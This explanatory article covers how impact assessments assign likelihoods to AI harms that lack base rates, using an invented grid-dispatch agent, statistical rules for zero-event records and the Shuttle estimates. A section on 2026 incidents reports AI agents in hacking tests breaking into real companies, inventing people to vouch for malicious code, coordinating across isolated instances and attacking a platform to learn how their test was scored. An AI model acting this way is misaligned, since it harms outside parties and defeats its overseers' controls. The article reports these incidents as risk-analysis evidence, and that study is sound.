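# Assigning probabilities to AI harms that have no historical base rates

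## What does an impact assessment ask for when it asks how likely a harm is?

An impact assessment is a structured review of the harms a system could cause and how the people in charge of it will address them. They carry it out before or during the system's use. The practice comes from environmental law. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to set out the expected effects of projects such as dams and highways before building them. The practice later spread to data protection law, and regulators, standards bodies and companies now apply it to AI. For each harm, the assessor usually has to say how bad it would be and how likely it is.

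An assessor can estimate how likely a harm is when there are past cases to count. An insurer, for example, estimates the chance of a house fire by counting the fires among comparable houses. The result is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a relevant set of past cases. That set is called the reference class. Some AI harms have base rates too. A hospital can count how often a scan-reading model misses a tumour. But for a harm at the top of the severity scale, such as a nationwide power failure, there are no past cases in which an AI system was the cause, and the assessment still requires a likelihood.

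The field exists because of how law and standards define risk. Under the EU's AI Act, risk is the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm; the definition stands in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions. A US text has nearly the same formula. In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, risk is a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. (Statisticians give the word "likelihood" a narrower technical sense. On risk forms it simply means probability.)

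Neither definition specifies how to combine the two. The simplest way is to multiply them. A 50% chance of losing €2 million and a 0.1% chance of losing €1 billion both give an expected loss of €1 million. But the second result is less trustworthy, because it depends more on getting the likelihood right and the assessor has less evidence for estimating it. The 50% can be too low by at most a factor of two, since probabilities stop at 100%. The 0.1% could easily be ten times too low, which would make the expected loss €10 million, and many years without a loss would do little to reveal the mistake.

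### Bands and matrices

Most forms ask the assessor to pick a likelihood band, which is a step on a probability scale, rather than give a percentage. A well-documented example is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists its five bands. They describe the chance of an event over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over the next two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster.

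| Score | Chance over five years | Equivalent, if the chance is the same every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | rarer than once in 2,500 years |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | once in 2,500 to once in 500 years |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | once in 500 to once in about 100 years |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | once in about 100 to once in about 18 years |
| 5 | above 25% | more often than once in about 18 years |

The last column is a conversion between annual and five-year chances. If each year has an independent chance *q* of an event, the chance of at least one event in five years is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵, so a five-year chance of 1% corresponds to about 0.2% a year.

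The scale is logarithmic. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), which describes an earlier edition of the register, puts the likelihood in each column at about five times that in the column before. It also explains that the top band starts as low as 25% because every event in the register is fairly unlikely.

The length of the time window alone can change the score. A hazard with a 0.3% chance each year has about a 0.6% chance over two years, which is a score of 2, and about a 1.5% chance over five years, which is a score of 3. A likelihood is close to meaningless without both a stated period and a stated event. The UK scores give the chance that one particular bad but plausible version of each risk happens at least once in the window.

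A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood bands on one axis and severity levels on the other, and a risk's position on the grid determines how it ranks against others. The national register has five severity levels, from minor to catastrophic, which assessors derive from consequences for human welfare, essential services, the economy, security and several other areas. Local planners also use risk matrices. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) has the same five likelihood bands, labelled from "very low" to "very high", and sorts its risks into overall ratings of low, moderate, severe and critical. Such ratings have arithmetic faults, but they are popular because they let a manager compare a flood with a cyber attack on one page.

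### An invented example: the grid operator

Suppose a national electricity operator wants an AI agent to take over dispatch, which means deciding minute by minute which power stations run and how much power each produces, so that supply matches demand. Human controllers do this now, and no operator has let such an agent dispatch a national grid. The impact assessment form has a field for the likelihood that the agent will cause a national blackout within five years, with the five UK bands as the options.

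Severity is easier to judge than likelihood. On the UK scale, a catastrophic event is one with the biggest impacts, such as many casualties and deaths and high economic costs. The UK government rates a national power outage as catastrophic because the failure would spread quickly to water, communications and transport.

No one can answer the likelihood field until its terms are defined more precisely. Here, "national blackout" means that the whole network loses supply at least once within five years of the agent going live. "Caused by the agent" is harder to define, but a sensible reading is that the blackout would not have happened if the human controllers had stayed in charge. If a storm destroys so many lines that no dispatcher could have kept the system up, the agent did not cause the blackout. The agent did cause it if it was running with too little reserve and the controllers would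 have kept the system up through the storm. An intruder taking over the agent to attack the grid would count as a malicious risk under the UK conventions, with a two-year window, so the operator gives that case a separate entry.

There is some evidence on how likely a national blackout is, though it answers a different question. The energy minister Michael Shanks told Parliament in September 2025 that Great Britain's transmission system had never completely shut down and that the national register rated the likelihood of a complete shutdown as low (Shanks (2025), in *Energy*). That year's blackout in Spain and Portugal showed that a modern grid can collapse. The UK government's *NESO’s North Hyde report*, a response to an inquiry by the national system operator, describes the Iberian collapse as a chain of cascading events and voltage problems with no single cause, and still rates the likelihood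 of a total failure in Great Britain as low.

These figures cover blackouts from any cause on a grid that people run. The operator cannot use them as an upper limit for its own entry, because they do not include the agent, which is a new cause. The risk the agent adds might be a tiny fraction of the existing risk or several times larger.

### What the main instruments require

Only some of the best-known instruments for assessing AI require the assessor to state a likelihood, and none of those require it to be a number.

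The most demanding is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are, roughly, large-scale harms specific to those models. The Act is vague about how to do this, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Code is meant to fill that gap. Signing it is voluntary. CSET says signatories gain a presumption that they comply with the Act, but under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition).

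Two measures in the Code's safety chapter concern likelihood, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces both. Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, in which signatories start from written scenarios and work out the ways a risk could lead to actual harm. Measure 3.4 then requires them to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk they have identified, even if no such harm has happened yet. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

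A provider can choose the format of its estimates, which may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code gives three examples: a grid of percentage ranges against ranges of damage in euros, a grid with entries like "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a single score such as "moderate" or "critical". The single score does not show the probability separately, so a provider that uses it can meet the format requirement without telling readers how likely it thinks the harm is.

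Even a separate word for the probability leaves the number unclear, as the British blackout risk shows. Shanks called its likelihood low. On Staffordshire's labels, "low" means 0.2 to 1%. But according to The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks*, the 2023 national register put the likelihood of the national transmission system failing at 1 to 5%, which Staffordshire labels "medium". The official estimate may have changed between 2023 and the minister's answer, but a reader can't tell from the word "low".

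Signatories can choose the format of their estimates, but their estimation methods have to be at least state of the art, which the Code's glossary places beyond best practice. They also have to take account of the information they gathered earlier, for which the Code suggests sources such as incident databases, forecasts of general trends, and expert interviews or panels. So a provider who calls a harm "unlikely" should have done serious work to reach that estimate. Outsiders may not see much of that work, because the Code only requires signatories to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

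The purpose of the estimate is also not entirely clear. A provider must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and Measure 4.1 requires it to define tiers for that decision. The tiers must refer to what the model can do, but including risk estimates is optional. A provider could therefore estimate a probability for each risk but base its release decision mainly on capability tests, with a safety margin for uncertainty. This seems defensible, since capabilities are easier to test than the chance of a catastrophe, but a careless probability estimate might go through the process without affecting the decision.

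The Code would not apply to the grid operator, because its safety chapter covers providers of models but not the AI systems built on them. If the company whose model runs inside the dispatch agent is a signatory, it would estimate the model's systemic risks across all foreseeable uses, so the operator could not simply copy that figure into a form about one grid.

An operator in the United States would be more likely to start from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023 and is now revising. Its central part, *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists outcomes for organisations to aim at. Map 5.1 is that the organisation has identified and documented the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, including beneficial ones. The suggested evidence is expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders, "or other data". Most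 of this is evidence about the past. The dispatch agent has no incident reports, and the closest past uses of AI were in contexts that are not very similar, so the operator is left mainly with expected use and any "other data" it can find.

Under Measure 1.1 of the NIST framework, organisations choose ways to measure their risks, starting with the most significant, and properly document the risks they will not or cannot measure. An assessment can therefore legitimately state that a risk's likelihood is unknown. The process is somewhat circular, because picking out the most significant risks already requires some view of how likely they are. But NIST is explicit that failing to measure a risk does not make it either high or low, so a field left blank, or filled with the lowest band for lack of data, does not show that the risk is low.

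The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, has its own method, HUDERIA, for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. Assessors consider how grave a harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether it could be reversed and how probable it is. For the probability, a reasoned judgement in words is enough.

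Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has no field for likelihood. It is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for automated systems that make, or help make, administrative decisions. The total score from the answers places the system in one of four impact levels. The questions about harm cover how strongly a decision could affect people's rights, health or economic interests, how long the effects would last and whether they are reversible. The percentages that separate the four levels are shares of the available points, not probabilities. Other questions, such as those about the system's design and data, bear on likelihood indirectly. This approach avoids the need for a base rate, but two systems with the same worst outcome can get similar scores even if one is a thousand times more likely to produce it.

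### Probability without a frequency

Suppose the operator ticks "1 to 5%". It is not obvious what it has claimed.

On one view, a probability is a long-run frequency. The entry then means that, over a great many comparable five-year periods, between one and five in every hundred would contain a blackout that the agent caused. But there is only one grid and one agent, and the supplier will probably replace the agent with a newer version before five years are over. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who did much to develop the frequency view, held that probability applies only to long series of repeatable events, not to single events. If he was right, no entry is correct, and the honest choice is to leave the field empty.

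The other main view takes a probability to be a degree of belief. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1920s and 1930s, and tied belief to betting so that it would be more than a feeling. For example, an assessor might choose between winning a prize if the blackout happens and winning the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of a hundred is marked. If the assessor is indifferent when exactly two of the balls are marked, the assessor's probability for the blackout is 2%. The event does not have to be repeatable. The rules of probability still constrain degrees of belief, because someone whose beliefs break them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

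That discipline is fairly weak, though, because two informed engineers can hold consistent beliefs and put the blackout at 0.1% and 10%, and five years without a blackout would not prove either wrong. A stronger check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an assessor gives 20% to many different events, about a fifth of them should occur. Calibration takes very long to check when the probabilities are low. Someone who gives 0.2% to five hundred independent events should expect only one to happen, so hardly anybody has a track record that could support an entry in the lowest band.

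Governments already put both kinds of probability on the same chart. For accidents and natural hazards, the UK government worked out likelihoods from extensive data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, assessors weighed the intent of possible attackers against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then turned the result into a percentage so that both kinds of risk could share a matrix. A flood with a long record and an attack that nobody has yet attempted can therefore end up in the same column. The dispatch agent belongs with the accidents by type, but the evidence about it looks more like the evidence about attackers, because it concerns what the agent can do, how it tends to behave, and how much the grid can withstand.

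An assessor can fill in the field by treating the entry as a degree of belief, but a single figure may not show where the uncertainty comes from. Some of it is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance variation. Storms and equipment failures would still happen at unpredictable times even if the operator understood the grid perfectly. The rest is epistemic, meaning it comes from not knowing enough. For example, the operator does not know how the agent will react to a combination of faults that was never in its training data. More testing could reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

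A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the operator is 90% confident that the agent has no serious flaw, in which case the five-year chance of a blackout is 0.01%. It assigns the remaining 10% to a hidden flaw that would raise the chance to 20%. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%, so the operator ticks "1 to 5%". But the right entry is the lowest band if the agent is sound and "5 to 25%" if it is flawed. A good test for the flaw would move the entry a long way up or down.

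The UK methodology deals with part of this problem by giving each score a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. The published charts show the uncertainty as lines extending from each dot. The grid operator's form has only the five boxes, with no place to record confidence. Another operator with an older, thoroughly studied system whose five-year blackout risk really is 2% would tick the same box.

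## What can be inferred from the fact that a harm has never happened?

No AI agent has ever caused a national blackout. Whether the operator can reasonably tick the lowest band for that reason alone depends on how many chances agents have had to cause one. Surgeons faced the same problem in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some reported series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that such a series does not mean the risk is zero, and that they could use a simple formula to work out how high it could still be.

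### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening in every trial, and the trials do not affect one another. The chance of seeing no event in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* once *n* is above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can be 95% confident that the risk of death per operation is at most about 3%.

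The grid operator has no trials to count, since nobody has yet let an agent dispatch a national grid. If twenty other operators had each run a comparable agent for five years without a blackout, a total of 100 operator-years, the upper limit would be about 3% a year. That is 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14% over five years, which falls in the second-highest band, "5 to 25%". Supporting "below 0.2%" with 95% confidence would require an annual limit of 0.04%, and so 3/0.0004 = 7,500 operator-years, which would take the twenty operators 375 years to collect.

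The 14% is the highest risk that the record does not rule out, and using it as a best guess can be less cautious than it looks. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example from Smith's family. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The programme had never produced a false alarm, so the rule of three put the false-alarm rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that limit as the estimate assumes that false alarms are as common as the record allows, which implies that the baby had less than a 2% chance of being ill. With the paper's best estimate of the false-alarm rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance was 5.3%.

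An operator could make a similar mistake when choosing between two systems. If one has run for 100 years without an incident and the other for 1,000, the first gets an upper limit ten times as high even if the two are equally safe. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of such incoherent comparisons, and of pessimism that builds up when someone combines several of these limits in one calculation.

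### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

To get an estimate instead of a limit, the assessor needs a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each possible rate was before the assessor saw the record. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Under his rule of succession, which follows from this prior, the chance of an event in the next trial after *n* trials without one is 1/(*n* + 2), as if the assessor had seen two extra trials, one with an event and one without. The chance of at least one event in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), so after 100 operator-years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next five operator-years is 5/106, or 4.7%.

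The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% than on rates in between. It has the same effect as adding half an event and half a non-event to the data, so after *n* trials without an event, the estimated chance of one on the next trial is 0.5/(*n* + 1).

| Method, after 100 quiet operator-years | Next year | Next five years | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (95% upper limit) | 3% | 14% | 5 to 25% |
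| Laplace's rule (estimate) | 1.0% | 4.7% | 1 to 5% |
| Jeffreys prior (estimate) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1 to 5% |

Both priors are meant to be neutral, but each gives even odds that the agent causes a blackout in more than half of all years, which would be a strange thing to believe about a power grid. If the data contained many events, they would outweigh the prior. With no events, swapping one prior for the other halves the answer. Winkler and colleagues conclude that the assessor should use a prior that reflects what people know. In one of their examples, 167 patients have received a new contrast dye and none has had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. If the assessor instead starts from the old dye's known risk of 0.15% and thinks a risk above 0.75% is unlikely, the upper limit drops to 0.11%.

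An informed prior could get the operator into the lowest band, depending on how firmly the operator holds it. Suppose two engineers both start from an average of 0.1% a year, but one gives that opinion the weight of 10 years of observation and the other gives it the weight of 1,000 years. After the 100 quiet years, the first engineer's estimate is 0.045% over five years, which is in the lowest band, and the second's is 0.45%, which is not. The less certain engineer ends up with the lower figure because holding an average of 0.1% loosely amounts to thinking that the agent is almost certainly fine but has a small chance of being terrible, and 100 quiet years are good evidence that it isn't terrible. Neither engineer got the 0.1% from the record, though, and it is hard to see where they would have got it for a new kind of system.

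Even a longer record that includes an event can leave its probability uncertain. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, compared ways of estimating the chance of a solar storm as big as the one in 1859, the largest on their list. Extrapolating from the sizes of recent storms gave 0.7% per decade, while Laplace's rule, applied to one such storm and the 165 years since without another, gave 11.3%.

### Why 100 quiet years may count for less

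All of these calculations require independent trials with a constant probability. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract, states this condition for the rule of three. The operator's 100 years could violate it in several ways.

One is the choice of what to count. Counting days instead of years barely changes the result (Laplace's rule gives 4.8% instead of 4.7%), but counting dangerous moments can change it a lot. Suppose only severe storms test the agent. If the other twenty grids had ten severe storms between them, and this operator expects two in the next five years, the upper limit is 45% instead of 14%. The record alone can't settle which count is right, because that depends on how the agent might fail.

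The trials may also be less independent than they look. If all twenty operators run copies of the same model, every copy has the same flaws. In the extreme case, where a fault would appear everywhere at once or not at all, the twenty operators together provide only five independent years of evidence. After five years without the harm, the upper limit on the chance of it occurring in the next five would be 95%, so the record would be almost useless.

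AI systems also change quickly. Once the supplier replaces the model, the earlier record describes a different agent from the new one, which might be safer or might be capable of things the old one never tried. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem in July 2026. It had let the models in its hacking tests use the open internet, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier generations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable, and some of them used the access to target real people and organisations.

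Human extinction poses a further difficulty because nobody can look back on a record that contains it. Even if extinction had been very likely in every past century, anyone asking about it today would find that it had not happened. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe this as an "anthropic shadow" over the historical record and note that most estimates of such risks ignore it.

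Philosophers disagree about how much the anthropic shadow weakens survival as evidence of safety. One reply is that survival is still evidence, because a very dangerous world would be less likely to have anyone in it by now. The dispute has little practical effect for AI now, since capable agents have existed for only a few years and so short a record would support only a weak upper limit on the probability of harm anyway. It doesn't affect the grid example, because people survive blackouts and record them.

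### Borrowing a record from something similar

If the agent's own record is too limited, the operator can look for a reference class with more cases. But any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data don't show which class matters most. This is called the reference class problem. The dispatch agent, for example, is a way of running a national grid, a piece of industrial control software and an AI agent with access to critical equipment.

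The problem is much worse for the largest harms. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the chance that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction. The figures below cover fifty years, and the averages give less weight to the classes and cases that Freitas-Groff found less informative.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Range | Weighted average |
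|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | share of existing species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | share with a serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

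The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. People who think of advanced AI as a new species, and of humans as the large animals that died out after humans arrived, will be alarmed, while people who group it with asteroids and supernovae will not. Both comparisons have obvious weaknesses, since asteroids do not pursue goals and the causes that drive animals extinct may have little in common with anything an AI would do.

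The figure for past inventions is weak for a different reason. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the percentages come from applying the Jeffreys prior to a short list of non-events. With seven inventions and no extinctions, the prior alone gives about 6% for the eighth. The length of the list is also a matter of opinion, because somebody has to decide which inventions would have seemed threatening at the time.

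Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics of this kind of forecasting see such spreads as a reason not to use the numbers at all. Freitas-Groff acknowledges the complaint that the method becomes "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it, but replies that some classes are still more plausible than others and that the exercise shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. That seems right, and it is useful in an argument, but it does not help much with choosing one of the five UK bands, since the range covers four of them.

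### Learning from near misses

Even if a harm has never happened, there may have been near misses. Beard and colleagues cite the risk analyst Gordon Woo, who argues that models of rare disasters should include near misses because the historical record usually contains too few actual disasters.

The nuclear industry has the best-developed version of this, called precursor analysis. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to estimate their rate by counting them, but pumps fail and valves stick fairly often. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed such events at American reactors. For each one, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safety systems would also have failed, allowing core damage. If that probability is at least one in a million, the event counts as a precursor. Adding up the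 probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives a rough accident rate, even if no accident has occurred.

Suppose the twenty grid operators reported four occasions in their 100 years when the agent made a serious error and the controllers stepped in. Engineers study the four cases and conclude that the chances of a blackout were 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%. These add up to 0.085 expected blackouts in 100 years, which is 0.085% a year or about 0.4% over five years. That would put the entry in the "0.2 to 1%" band. The estimate is lower than those from Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior because it uses information about near misses that a count of blackouts leaves out.

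The estimate is only as accurate as those four percentages. If the worst near miss really had a 50% chance of ending in a blackout, the five-year figure would be 2.6%. The engineers need a sound model of what stood between the error and the blackout, which requires estimating the steps on the way to the harm. They also need the operators to notice and report their near misses. The sum also leaves out blackouts caused by kinds of failure that have not yet occurred in a milder form.

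### The agent intrusions of 2026

Few near misses involving AI agents acting outside their authority were public until the second half of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Google all disclosed that agents had targeted real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. In a typical test, the agent gets a made-up target and has to find hidden data. Some of the agents at Anthropic and Google broke into real companies instead, after set-up mistakes had left them connected to the internet. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and one tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how their test was scored.

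These cases give assessors something to count for the first time.

| Search or test | Runs or transcripts | Runs that took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search | about 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| OpenAI | tens of thousands | about 700 | roughly 1 in 30 to 1 in 140 |

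The first row comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the second from a later assessment in which Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident. The Mythos 5 figure is from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The OpenAI counts are from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator. Google's case adds three break-ins, but Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) doesn't give the total number of runs, so we can't calculate a frequency from it.

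The shares differ by a factor of millions, mostly because the denominators measure different things. Anthropic's wider search included huge numbers of transcripts unrelated to hacking. AISI's 122 runs all had what an intrusion requires: an open connection, a difficult hacking task and no filters against misuse. AISI's figure is the most useful one for an agent in those conditions, but it would badly overstate the risk for an ordinary office assistant. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

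The rule of three applies to part of AISI's data. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, so the remaining five models had a clean record over 44 runs. If it makes sense to treat those five models as one, the upper limit on their rate is about 7% per run. Their true rate could therefore still be higher than the 1 in 35 that AISI saw for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The assumption of independence fails here too. At AISI, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the same attack. Counting that as one event is as reasonable as counting it as 700. Rates also differ between models. When Anthropic simulated one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with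 about 30% for two newer models.

The counts of known incidents are probably too low. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January. Google's break-ins happened in May, but the company did not confirm them until September. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) investigated reports of further activity by OpenAI agents between March and September and found that some records had been erased or were inaccessible.

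These numbers don't show how close any of the incidents came to a catastrophe. A precursor analysis would need the probability that each incident could have led to one, and there is no agreed model for estimating it. The people closest to the incidents interpret them differently. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the OpenAI case, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Anthropic called its own incidents serious but stressed that its models had stuck to their assigned tasks, had not worked together and had not tried to hide anything. Google did not regard its case as misalignment.

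The result depends on which of these readings one adopts. The disclosures describe nine episodes if Google's three break-ins are counted separately. If each episode had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the combined chance was about 0.9%. If each had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, it was about 0.0009%. Nobody has the evidence to choose between those two numbers, although some details of the incidents are relevant. AISI reports that in several cases an alert person, rather than a technical barrier, narrowly stopped the agent.

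The grid operator can't convert this evidence into a five-year chance of a blackout, because a run of a hacking test isn't comparable to a year of dispatching power. But it can no longer argue that no agent is known to have exceeded its authority. It could also collect its own evidence by running the agent alongside the human controllers before handing over control, and logging every instruction they would have had to overrule.

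## Why do assessors enter "negligible", and when is that entry justified?

The grid operator still has to tick a box, and with no past cases to count, the lowest band is tempting. Many forms label that band "very low" or "negligible". Nobody seems to have published an audit of the likelihood entries in completed assessments of catastrophic AI risk, so it is unclear how often assessors choose it. The claim that "negligible" is the default is an inference from the design of the forms and the interests of the people who complete them, supported by similar estimates in other fields.

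### How the entry comes about

Assessors often treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. The dispatch agent has caused no blackouts, but the operator would need 7,500 operator-years without one to support the lowest band from the record alone. A record with no harm in it is evidence of safety only if a real problem would probably have shown up there.

Misuse on Anthropic's contractor platforms would have left no flag. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters that stop the company's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, and the setting that switched them off also switched off the logging. About 50,000 people had access. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic rated the risk as very low without considering these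 platforms. It has since changed that rating to "low". It also used a model to search the old conversations, which flagged 1,197 transcripts. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. That result is better evidence than the absence of flags, because the search could have found misuse.

A form with no box for "unknown" also pushes assessors toward "negligible". A blank field looks unfinished, and an assessor who ticks a high band has to defend it with evidence that does not exist. The lowest band raises the fewest questions. Missing information can also be recorded as a "no" before it reaches the form. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that automated research posed a very low risk and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

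Short time horizons hide risks that grow. Suppose the chance that the agent causes a blackout is 0.02% in its first year and doubles every year as the operator gives it more control. The total chance is about 0.6% over five years but only 0.06% over the first two. An operator that fills in a new one-year form with the same bands each year can correctly tick the lowest band four times in a row.

Some methods also screen out harms that seem implausible. For example, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), a research project rather than an official procedure, has judges rate from 1 to 5 how plausible it is that a harm will occur in the United States in 2029. Under its scoring guide, a scenario that needs technology or regulation that does not exist gets a 1. This is a sensible way to discard fantasies, but AI can change a lot in three years. In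 2023, a screen like this would probably have discarded a scenario in which an agent breaks into real companies during a test.

The assessor may also want the project to go ahead, or work for someone who does. The operator's own staff would complete its form, and a higher band could delay the project by months. AI developers rate their own models too, and outside reviewers have had limited independence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Developers do not always pick the lower rating. In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, which is roughly the risk that a model acts in ways its developers would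 reject. Incentives make a low entry more likely but do not show that a particular entry is wrong.

Even an assessor with nothing to gain may neglect rare events. People who learn odds from experience tend to act as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are, partly because they have often never seen one. After 50 exposures to a 1% risk, a person has a 60% chance of never having seen the event. A power engineer who has worked for thirty years without a major blackout may therefore underestimate the risk of one. Vivid descriptions can have the opposite effect, so a colleague who has just read a detailed blackout scenario may overestimate it.

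### The Space Shuttle estimates

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report.

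In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that, at 1 in 100,000, one could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA did have a reference class. A safety officer had gone through nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". But having a crew on board is only a reason to want a safe rocket and is not evidence of how safe the rocket is.

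The estimates for the main engines varied almost as much. NASA's engineers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000 and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman (1987) later described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight early. Two engineers wrote the equivalent of 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that the chance could not be quantified. When Feynman pressed for a number, the manager said that success was 100% certain and then subtracted 1 in 100,000, which gave the lowest estimate of failure among the four.

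Hot gas had also eroded some of the O-rings on earlier flights, in one case by a third of the seal's radius, which officials described as a safety factor of three. But the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that NASA did not understand the joint. Each flight that survived the erosion made the next one easier to approve. Motherboard quotes Feynman's conclusion that officials had "fooled themselves".

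The flight record before *Challenger* could not have settled the dispute. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of such a run was 79% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight and almost 100% at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, so the run was only weak evidence for the managers' figure. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two Shuttles. That record is consistent with any risk from about 0.2% to 5% per flight, so it supports the engineers' figure without establishing it exactly. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been about one in a million.

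Feynman suggested that NASA's managers may have given their number to reassure the government so that it would keep funding the agency, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so poorly with their own engineers. An outsider who sees only the number on a form cannot tell which explanation is right.

### What a low entry does in a risk matrix

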